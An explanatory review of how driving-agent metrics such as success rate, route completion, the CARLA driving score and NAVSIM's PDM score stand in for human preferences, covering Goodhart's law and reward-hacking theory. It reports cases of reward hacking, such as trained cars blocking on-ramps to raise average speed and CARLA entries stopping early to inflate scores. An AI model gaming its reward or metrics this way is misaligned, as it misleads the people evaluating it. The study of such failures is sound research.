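# Success rate and route completion as stand-ins for human preferences

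## What the metrics measure and how they came to stand for preferences

A task metric is a number that a fixed rule assigns to an agent's behaviour on a task. For a self-driving car in a simulator, it may be the share of trips on which the car reaches its destination, or the share of the route it covers before the trip ends. For a program that writes software, it may be the share of tests its code passes. Researchers use these numbers to compare agents, and readers tend to assume that an agent with a higher number behaves more as people would want. These readers are treating the metric as a proxy, an easily computed stand-in for something that is hard to measure.

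In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) state that success rate and route completion "serve as a proxy for human preferences". They trained driving agents in a simulator under a human supervisor, who watched and took over whenever the driving looked wrong. They then tested the agents alone, mainly on these two metrics. The supervisors knew how the simulator computes both metrics. The learning agent had no access to them, whereas the paper notes that earlier work had used such metrics as rewards.

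Researchers use proxies mostly because human feedback takes a lot of paid time. Peng and colleagues recruited five paid college students with driving licences, who practised until they had completed at least ten successful episodes. Sessions lasted up to an hour, with three hours of rest after each. In most of the experiments, the driving simulation advanced ten steps per second so that time felt realistic to the person at the wheel. At that pace, a supervisor would need about 28 hours to watch the million steps that each fully automatic baseline took. The team ran those baselines five times each, and repeated the human experiments less often "due to limited human resources". By contrast, *MetaDrive* (2021), which introduced one of the simulators in the study, reports speeds of 300 frames per second, and scoring an episode when it ends takes no extra work.

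Asking people for ratings is also difficult. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US found that human evaluators gave widely differing scores for driving. The laboratory's explanation is that people readily spot bad driving but aren't trained to score it or to judge whether weaving is worse than speeding.

### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, nowadays usually a neural network. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a mapping from each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. In reinforcement learning the agent receives a number at each step, the reward, and training adjusts the policy so as to make the total as large as possible. The total over one episode is the return:

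Return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r_t is the reward at step t. (Many algorithms also discount later rewards a little.) A policy's performance is the return it would earn on average, which researchers estimate by running it for a number of episodes and taking the mean. Other metrics work the same way, with some other score per episode in place of the return. Knox and colleagues point out that two metrics will typically rank the same policies differently, so a poorly chosen metric leads even a perfect learning algorithm to the wrong behaviour.

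The reward and the reported metric can be closely related. In MetaDrive, the agent earns a point for each metre it moves forward, up to a tenth of a point per step for speed, and 10 points for arriving, and it loses 5 points if the episode ends in a crash or off the road. The points for forward movement add up to the distance covered, which is the numerator of route completion. The arrival bonus rewards the same event that success rate counts, but it is worth only as much as ten metres of progress. *MetaDrive* nonetheless recommends success rate over return for comparing agents on new roads, because return varies drastically with road length and traffic density. This reason concerns comparability rather than human preferences.

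### Whose preferences

Human preference here means how the people concerned would rank an agent's possible behaviours. For a car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents, and society at large.

Stakeholders' interests can conflict in ordinary traffic. A passenger late for a train wants the car to pull into a gap at the junction, but the cyclist in that gap wants it to wait. An operator gains from more trips per hour, while people who live along the route prefer slower cars. A regulator may insist on the speed limit on a road where everybody exceeds it. Knox and colleagues add that the proper weights differ between regions and manufacturers, and even for the same car in different settings, so an ideal design might need many scoring functions, or one that takes the setting as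 an input. They looked for research on how to measure a scoring function's fit with stakeholders' interests and found none.

The Proxy Value Propagation experiments use a narrower definition of human preferences, counting only the supervisor's. Peng and colleagues told their subjects to step in when they saw danger, when the car broke a traffic rule, or when they would have driven differently. The subjects were 20 to 30 years old, all had played video games, and none represented pedestrians.

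A formula needs a single answer to all this, and whoever sets its weights supplies one.

### Success rate, route completion and the driving score

Success rate has the simplest formula:

Success rate = successful episodes ÷ test episodes

In MetaDrive, "successful" means that the agent arrived at its destination. In the simulator's general driving tasks, a crash ends the episode, so a successful episode is also free of crashes. In the safety tasks, which Peng and colleagues used, a collision adds 1 to a separate cost count and the car drives on, so it can hit several vehicles and still succeed. With keyboard control, their method had a success rate of 0.857 and about 0.9 crashes per episode. The human demonstrations they recorded had a success rate of 0.97 and 0.39 crashes per episode.

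Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes built on the CARLA driving simulator, also reports a success rate, but its test is stricter. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) requires the car to reach its destination in time without breaking any rule. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) describes the condition as completing the route without a "disqualifying" infraction, meaning any infraction except failing to maintain a minimum speed. A success rate of 0.7 on Bench2Drive therefore reflects quite different driving from the same score on MetaDrive's safety tasks.

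Route completion gives partial credit:

Route completion = distance covered along the route ÷ length of the route

By itself it carries no information about how the car covered the distance. CARLA's public leaderboard therefore multiplies it by a penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the score for one route as

Driving score = R × P

where R is route completion in percent and P starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor with each infraction. Suppose a car covers 80% of its route, hits another vehicle (factor 0.6) and runs a red light (factor 0.7). Its driving score is 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. Repeat offences compound: a car that covers 90% of a route scores 90 with no red light run, 63 with one and 44.1 with two.

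In March 2025 CARLA changed the penalty, because participants had found that stopping early could pay better than driving on. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with

P = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 (multiplied) | Coefficient in 2.1 (summed) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
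| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The drive from the example now scores 80 ÷ 2.1 = 38.1, although the car did the same things. CARLA advises against comparing results across the two versions. Under both versions, a car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that drives faultlessly for half the route and then stops. Stakeholders would probably not consider those two drives equally good.

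The leaderboard's overall score is the mean over all routes. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026), the CARLA leaderboard includes a penalty for slow driving in its score, while Bench2Drive leaves the penalty out of its driving score and reports speed separately as "efficiency". *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites scores for the driving model Hydra-NeXt of 65.89 when slow driving is penalised and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own protocol, which also relaxes the time limit. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that Bench2Drive's routes of roughly 150 metres make high scores easier to reach than on the leaderboard.

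Driving score and success rate can also diverge within one benchmark. In the results that *Bench2Drive-Plan* collects, the planners PLUTO and DriveTransformer both succeed on 35.91% of routes, but their driving scores are 64.74 and 60.20. The best system in that comparison, HiP-AD, has a driving score of 86.77 but fails the success criterion on three routes in ten.

### Scoring a plan instead of a drive

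All the scores so far come from closed-loop evaluation, in which the agent acts, the simulated world responds, and the agent must handle the situations its own driving creates. Wang and colleagues call this the gold standard, but a run on CARLA takes hours per model and the results vary between runs. Open-loop evaluation is much faster and almost perfectly repeatable. The agent receives recorded sensor data and returns a plan for the next few seconds, and a program scores the plan. The car never carries out the plan, so small errors can't grow into large ones.

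The traditional open-loop score is average displacement error, the mean distance between where the plan puts the car and where a human driver actually went:

Average displacement error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) ÷ T

where d_t is the gap in metres at time t. Lower is better. A related score, final displacement error, keeps only the last gap. Of all these metrics, displacement error has the most literal link to human behaviour, since a recorded person supplies the standard. But it is one person on one occasion. If the recorded driver overtook a parked van at once and the plan waits for an oncoming car to pass, the plan collects a large error for a choice that many drivers would make. *NAVSIM* (2024) raises this objection, that displacement errors penalise safe plans for departing from the recording, and proposes a benchmark that checks a plan's consequences instead.

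NAVSIM takes real recorded scenes and asks the agent for a single four-second plan. A simple simulation moves the car along it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The resulting PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model, is

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) ÷ 12

All five parts lie between 0 and 1. NC (no collision) drops to 0 for a collision that is the car's fault, or to 0.5 if the car hits a static object. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. These two multiply the rest, so a 0 on either makes the score for the scene 0. EP (ego progress) compares the distance gained with what the rule-based planner could safely have gained. TTC (time to collision) falls to 0 if the car, at its current speed and heading, would come too close to hitting something, and C (comfort) checks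 acceleration and jerk against fixed limits. A plan that makes 80% of the reference progress and passes every other check scores 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92. If the same plan fails TTC by following the car in front too closely, it scores 0.5.

Recorded human drivers average 94.8 out of 100 on the NAVSIM test set. They pass the collision, road and time-to-collision checks every time and the comfort check almost every time, so nearly all of the missing 5.2 points come from progress, where they average 87.5. Drivers lose progress points for going more slowly than a rule-based planner estimates they safely could have. Perhaps they were too cautious, but the score doesn't measure whether their passengers wanted that caution.

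The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, and *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives its formula. The score adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplying terms, and lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average. Wang and colleagues describe a further change that takes human behaviour into account again, by not penalising a plan for breaking a rule that the recorded human also broke.

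Papers differ on whether to call the PDM score closed-loop or open-loop. *FlowR2A* (2026), a paper on learning to plan from rewards, calls it closed-loop, since a controller steers a simulated car. *S2Planner* (2026) stresses that the planner is not queried again after the first frame and that the other cars do not react. By the definitions above, the score is therefore open-loop.

### Reporting, selecting and training

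A metric's effect on an agent depends on when the metric is used. If a team trains an agent, runs it once on the test routes and publishes the score, it has used the metric only for reporting. The score may mislead readers, but it has no effect on how the agent drives.

*FlowR2A*, by contrast, trains on the metric, using the PDM score both to construct its reward and to evaluate the result. The top entry in NAVSIM's first public competition in 2024, which drew 463 entries from 143 teams, had already trained on the metric. It learned to predict parts of the score for many candidate plans, then chose a plan by combining those predictions with a measure of similarity to human driving.

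Selection lies somewhere between the two and is easier to overlook. Training produces many versions of a policy, and if a team keeps the one with the best score, the metric shapes the final agent even if it was never part of a reward. This is hard to avoid with NAVSIM's first version. *S2Planner* notes that it has official training and test sets but no standard validation set, so a team that wants to choose fairly must set aside some of the training data for validation. The CARLA leaderboard allows 20 submissions a month, enough to try a fair number of variants. Peng and colleagues kept success rate and route completion away from their learner throughout training, but they tested each saved version of the agent on those metrics and reported the best one.

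## Theory: why a good proxy can fail once it is optimised

A metric can track people's preferences well on the driving they have seen, and still mislead once somebody trains or selects agents on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that patterns in past data tend to break down once somebody uses them "for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

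### Four ways for a metric to stop working

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a team tests twenty versions of a driving policy on a few dozen episodes each and keeps the one with the highest success rate. The winner is probably good, but it probably also faced easier traffic, so its next result will tend to be lower. If skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average reflects skill. The winner is still the best choice, but the team expects too much of it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest form to address, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score.

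Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. It occurs when optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range in which the link between metric and goal was observed. Suppose passengers prefer faster trips in city traffic, where cars drive at 20 to 40 km/h. A planner optimised for speed then drives at 80 km/h on the same street. One possible cause is an oversimplified model, such as a straight line that fits the data at the observed speeds but misses a curve at higher ones. The relationship may also change at a threshold. Following the car in front more closely saves a little time without visible harm until the gap is too short to stop in. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolating and extrapolating, and cautions that extremal failures often occur with little or no warning.

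Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention improves the proxy without improving the goal it is meant to measure. Careful drivers look far ahead and seldom brake hard, so a count of hard braking is a decent measure of care. An engineer can bring that count to zero by limiting the brake pressure in software, but this doesn't make the car look further ahead, and it makes the car take longer to stop in an emergency.

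Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. If a city ranks robotaxi operators by interventions per thousand kilometres, an operator can improve its ranking by moving its cars to empty ring roads. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" here, named after the story that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In their general description, a regulator ties an agent's incentives to a metric, and the agent finds a way to raise it that the regulator had not considered. This description fits a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for route completion, and the CARLA entrants who found that stopping early could raise their score.

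El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, and that long tails favour the strong form. A metric that misjudges every trip slightly is therefore less worrying than one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong.

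### A small example

Here are five invented trips by the same car on the same route. The metric is the share of the route covered in ten minutes, and the goal is the passenger's approval.

| Trip | Route covered in ten minutes | Approval (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4 |
| B | 65% | 6 |
| C | 70% | 5 |
| D | 75% | 8 |
| E | 80% | 7 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.8. On the best-fitting straight line, an increase of ten percentage points in route completion goes with 1.6 more points of approval.

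Now add trip F, on which the car covers the whole route in ten minutes by running red lights and squeezing past cyclists. The straight line predicts an approval of 10.8, above the scale's maximum of 10, but the passenger gives the trip a 1. An optimiser that can choose any of the six trips and scores them only by the metric picks F.

When all six trips are weighted equally, the correlation is −0.48. But if the car makes trip F only once in a thousand trips and the others equally often, the correlation is 0.77. Someone who checked the metric against passengers' ratings of ordinary driving would probably find nothing wrong with it.

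### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definitions on this kind of situation. They start from a base policy, meaning some known way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy reward is *r-correlated* with the true reward if the two have a correlation of r, greater than zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

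r = average of [(proxy − its mean) ÷ σ_proxy] × [(true − its mean) ÷ σ_true]

The means, the standard deviations σ and the outer average are all computed over the base policy's behaviour. The two rewards may differ by any amount on behaviour the base policy never produces.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does:

J(new policy, true reward) < J(base policy, true reward)

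where J is the average return. The base policy does two jobs here. It rules out silly proxies: a reward that is simply the true one with its sign reversed would also lead to bad results, but nobody would call it a proxy. It also sets a threshold, so that a merely mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. In the example, a base policy that makes trips A to E equally often has an average approval of 6. A policy that always makes trip F gets 1, which is reward hacking. One that always makes trip E gets 7, which isn't, even though passengers would have liked D better.

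Their traffic example uses a simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles. The proxy is average speed, and the base policy is a standard model of human driving. Under the base policy, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Training on average speed produced cars that block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moves freely, which raises the average, while the drivers on the ramp stay stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the base policy's behaviour gave almost no evidence of what happens when a car does.

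### A bound on the damage

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much true reward a new policy must gain, given what it gains on the proxy:

(gain in true reward) ÷ σ_true ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [(gain in proxy reward) ÷ σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The last term is a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. It depends on χ² (chi-squared divergence), which compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. It is calculated by squaring the new policy's frequency for each state and action, dividing by the base policy's frequency, summing the results and subtracting 1. χ² is 0 if the frequencies are unchanged and becomes very large if the new policy often visits states or takes actions that were rare under the base policy. A weaker correlation makes the penalty larger for the same χ².

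The bound can be applied to the trips if each trip counts as a single action. Suppose the base policy makes trips A to E equally often, and a new policy shifts towards the faster ones, making A to E 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% of the time respectively. Average progress rises from 70% to 72.5%, or 0.35 standard deviations, and χ² is 0.125. The bound guarantees that approval rises by at least 0.25 points, and the actual rise is 0.4.

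If the base policy makes trip F once in a thousand trips and a new policy makes only trip F, progress rises by 4.2 standard deviations, but χ² is 999 and the penalty is 20. The penalty is so large that the guarantee is worthless. A learner that maximised the bound instead of the raw metric would keep trip F rare.

The bound rests on some demanding assumptions. The new policy may not do anything that the base policy never does, so if the base policy never makes trip F, the theorem does not cover a new policy that makes it. Using the bound also requires knowing or estimating r, which measures how well the proxy tracks the true reward on ordinary behaviour. A positive bound guarantees an improvement, but the bound may never be positive, even when an improvement is possible. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy is better than the base policy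 on both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. For every r, they also construct a case in which maximising the bound leads to the best policy under the true reward.

The penalty applies to the states a policy reaches as well as to its actions, which matters in driving. A car that steers half a degree further left than a human at every step always acts much as a human would, but after a few seconds it is in the oncoming lane. Developers of chatbots commonly penalise only differences in actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. Their experiments partly support this. The table gives the true reward, in thousands, for the traffic simulator and for a simulator of diabetes patients in which the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. Each figure is the median of five runs, and higher (less negative) is better.

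| Policy | Traffic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the loss in the traffic simulator is about 25 times that of the base policy. Either penalty prevents this. Including states in the penalty helps only a little in the traffic simulator but is decisive with blood glucose. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, as judged by the true reward. A developer who can't observe the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, although the penalty on states and actions did well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

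### When the metric leaves something out

A common reason proxies fail is that they omit things people value. Route completion, for example, does not measure comfort, courtesy or compliance with the law. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes and people want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system receives a proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

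They first show that if optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Otherwise the system could still lower an omitted attribute to raise one that the proxy includes. They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

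Their main theorem is stronger: optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must end in a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or requires giving up more of the others. For example, the tenth minute saved on a trip matters less than the first and takes far more aggressive driving. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

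Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are both too weak and too strong as an account of proxy failure. They are too weak because an attribute the proxy omits may have a minimum that prevents any overall loss of value. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimisation ends at a value of about 4.25 wherever it starts. If it starts from 3 units of each, value falls from 6. If it starts from 2 of each, value rises slightly from 4, though it stays far below the achievable 6.6. The conditions are too strong because they exclude any scale of value with a lowest point, although proxies can fail on such scales too. In driving, there is usually a minimum. Tyres and brakes, for example, limit how rough a ride can get, and the theorem does not determine whether the harm of the roughest ride outweighs the time it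 saves.

A proxy that includes every attribute people care about can still fail, because its weights can be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with each of these attributes but trade them off differently than people do. Optimising such a proxy leads to an efficient compromise, where no attribute can rise without another falling, but it can be any efficient compromise, including the one people like least. For example, the PDM score gives comfort 2 points out of 12 and progress 5. Other things equal, a plan that fails the comfort check beats one that passes it if its progress score is more than 40 percentage points higher. Passengers would disagree about whether that trade-off is right.

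Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can agree with people almost perfectly and still fail when optimised. In their example, a railway junction has four possible switch settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy can agree with people exactly on the three safe settings but give the crash the highest value, so a strong optimiser will choose the crash. They prove that in a continuous world such a proxy exists however closely it must agree with people on sampled states, because the error can be confined to an arbitrarily small region. They stress that this shows such proxies exist, not that they are likely. They call their own construction not particularly natural, and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned.

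### Proxies that can never mislead

One might want a proxy that is safe however far it is optimised. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on one reward but lower on the other, and *unhackable* if no two policies differ in this way. A tie on either reward doesn't count as a difference in ranking.

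Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because it never scores a set of clean rooms above one that the owner likes more. If it rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer. So a proxy can sometimes leave things out without harm, if they matter little enough.

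This tolerance disappears once the agent may choose actions at random with any probabilities. A policy's average return is the expected number of visits to each state and action, multiplied by the reward there and summed. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in visit counts raises the return on one and lowers it on the other, and the agent can make that change because every random policy is available. Skalse and colleagues conclude that two reward functions are unhackable over all such policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same average return. If a reward function can express people's driving preferences at all, then any metric that distinguishes between policies but does not rank them perfectly will rank some pair in the wrong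 order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the result for finite sets of policies. In this version, an imperfect but informative and unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. A team choosing among twenty saved versions of a planner has a finite set of policies. But the theorem only guarantees that some such metric exists, and it may not be route completion.

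Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative, because a proxy counts as hackable even if it and the true reward disagree only by a tiny margin on the order of two policies that no training run would produce. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this makes practically every proxy in use hackable. Under their own narrower definition, hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy leaves the policy worse than a known starting point. That seems more useful for a developer who already has a planner that drives acceptably.

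### Repairing the proxy or preparing for the worst

People can keep correcting a proxy instead of leaving it fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model when a person updates the proxy at short intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. The system must also not waste resources and must change the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. Alternatively, the system could hold all omitted attributes constant, but this is hard when nobody has a full list of them.

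Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn correction into an algorithm. They keep the designer's proxy and learn a term to add to it:

corrected reward = proxy + correction

In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its behaviour with that of a reference policy. A person chooses which of the two they prefer, and the algorithm adjusts the correction to fit these choices. Two terms in the training objective keep the correction small where the proxy already ranked a pair correctly, and favour deductions for bad behaviour over bonuses for good behaviour. In the example above, a passenger would prefer an ordinary trip to trip F, so the algorithm would lower the reward for F and leave the rewards for A to E mostly unchanged.

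On benchmarks that include the on-ramp problem, this took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that a variant of the method learns about as efficiently as an earlier preference-based method, for small problems in which the true return is a weighted sum of known features. However, the preferences in their experiments came from a statistical model of choice, so the results don't show how well the method works with the inconsistent ratings that people give.

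Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, leave the proxy as it is and distrust it systematically. They consider every true reward that would have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The resulting guarantee resembles that of Laidlaw and colleagues:

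(gain in true reward) ÷ σ_true ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

where G is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. The difference is the G² under the root, which exempts from the penalty any change in behaviour that the proxy gain itself accounts for. For the policy that shifts slightly towards the faster trips, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.25 points of approval to 0.4, which is exactly what the policy achieves. Where the reference policy never goes, the worst case is arbitrarily bad, so the method gives the agent every reason to stay away. In experiments in five environments, Liu and colleagues obtained better worst-case results than with the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. A variant for rewards built from known features also reveals which features the worst case turns on, and a designer can check whether that case is plausible.

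None of these results gives a value of r for route completion, driving score or any other metric from the previous section. Estimating r would require ratings from the people concerned, and its value would depend on whose driving serves as the base policy. The theorems also can't be used to predict whether a particular training method, in a particular simulator, will find its equivalent of trip F. They prove that score and preference can diverge under optimisation. Measuring how far they diverge on a real benchmark requires training planners on the score and examining how they drive.

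## Audits of the scoring formulas

Auditing a score takes less computing than training a planner on it. An auditor reads the scoring rule, works out which behaviour it ranks highest, and asks whether people would agree. Sometimes people would disagree, as when some CARLA entrants raised their scores by stopping early.

### Parking early on the CARLA leaderboard

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, analysed the driving score of CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0, which multiplies the penalty factors of all infractions. Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies its score by a factor I between 0 and 1. If the route is L kilometres long and the car covers a fraction x of it, the expected score is about

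Expected driving score = 100 · x · I^(Lx)

Route completion grows in proportion to distance, but the penalty factor shrinks exponentially. The slope of this curve is 100 · I^(Lx) · (1 + x · L · ln I), which is zero at

x = −1 ÷ (L · ln I)

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L = 10.295 km and I = 0.43 for their own model, a version of the imitation-trained network TransFuser++. That value of I corresponds to hitting another vehicle about every 600 metres and making no other errors. The best x is then 0.115, or about 1.2 km of the route.

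| Distance driven | Route completion | Expected penalty factor | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4.9% | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| 1.2 km | 11.7% | 0.36 | 4.2 |
| 3 km | 29.1% | 0.08 | 2.3 |
| 5 km | 48.6% | 0.015 | 0.7 |
| 10.3 km | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

However long the route is, the score peaks after −1 ÷ ln I kilometres, unless the car reaches the end first. On routes of about ten kilometres, stopping early raises the score if I is below 0.907, as it is for a car that hits another vehicle every five kilometres. On Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes, the same car scores highest by driving to the end. Good drivers also gain nothing by stopping early. PDM-Lite, the rule-based program that TransFuser++ imitates, loses so little per kilometre (I is roughly 0.92) that it should finish its routes.

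Zimmerlin and colleagues then tried it. Since L and I were only estimates, they set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km. Its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while its route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%. In a second test, with a car that had not trained on the test town, the score rose from 1.08 to 3.73. The car drove exactly as before up to the stopping point. The measured scores are higher than the formula predicts, probably because infractions cluster and a few lucky routes raise the average.

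No leading entry on the official test routes had covered more than 18.1% of the distance. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all of them stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". The short distances are weak evidence of intent, because a car that gets stuck also covers little of the route. But some participants did stop on purpose. CARLA acknowledged this when it changed the formula, and blamed the exponential penalty for it.

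Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed to replace the accumulated penalty with the penalty per kilometre:

Normalised driving score = 100 · x · I

The normalised score rises linearly with progress along the route, so at a steady infraction rate it is always highest at the destination. Normalising also raises everyone's score, which is offset by multiplying each penalty factor by 0.2. Based on the reported averages for route completion and infraction score, the car would score about 4.8 if it drives on and 2.1 if it parks. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a paper on the weaknesses of learned driving planners, uses the normalised score on CARLA's long validation routes but keeps the official score on shorter benchmarks, including Bench2Drive.

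CARLA's own repair was the summed penalty of Leaderboard 2.1. If its coefficients add up to k per kilometre, then

Expected driving score = 100 · x ÷ (1 + k · L · x)

This also rises with x for every value of k, but more slowly as x grows. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous traffic scenarios, adopted the new formula within months.

### What the comfort score on Bench2Drive measured

Bench2Drive reports a comfort score next to its driving score. It cuts each drive into one-second segments and checks six quantities in each, including acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and yaw rate (how fast the car turns). The limits on these quantities come from nuPlan, an older benchmark built on recorded human driving. A segment counts as comfortable only if every frame stays within every limit, and the score is the percentage of comfortable segments.

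Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, reran eight driving models on all 220 routes and found that the comfort score mostly reflects how long a car stands still. The code assumes ten frames per second, although CARLA records twenty. It smooths the signals over too short a window and compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes every turn look 57 times as fast as it is. As a result, a car fails nearly every segment in which it moves. A stationary car passes all the checks and is credited with another comfortable segment every second.

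To correct the score, they first fixed the code and then replaced the one-second segments with 100 equal stretches of road per route, so that waiting doesn't raise a car's score.

| Model | Time stationary (%) | Comfort, original | Comfort, code fixed | Comfort, by distance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6 | 46.0 | 56.8 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7 | 39.3 | 79.1 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
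| SimLingo | 32.2 | 31.7 | 36.8 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8 | 22.8 | 61.4 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23.1 | 14.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4 | 22.8 | 32.6 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 23.5 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

In six of the eight rows, the original comfort score is within 2.4 points of the percentage of time the car stood still, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.97. Fixing the code lowers the correlation to 0.66, and scoring by distance lowers it to 0.06. VAD, which often gets stuck, falls from first place to fifth.

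Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that they designed the distance-based score to remove this correlation, so its disappearance doesn't show that the score measures comfort any better than the original. For a separate check, they assumed that faster driving should be less comfortable. The distance-based score falls as speed relative to surrounding traffic rises (r = −0.69), while the original score's correlation is weaker and could be due to chance (r = −0.41). With eight models, even the stronger correlation is only borderline significant.

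Several of the same researchers also compared twenty published methods in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*. Comfort on the original metric fell as driving score rose, with a correlation of −0.73. The method with the highest comfort score, 51.5, had a driving score of only 30.5, while the methods with the best driving scores had comfort scores near 20. Taken at face value, this would mean that safer driving is less comfortable.

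The paper gives two main explanations. One is that the metric rewards inaction, so bad drivers who stall at junctions look smooth. The other is that nuPlan's limits describe ordinary driving, whereas Bench2Drive consists of emergencies that often call for hard braking or swerving. The metric would then penalise the manoeuvres that earn a good driving score.

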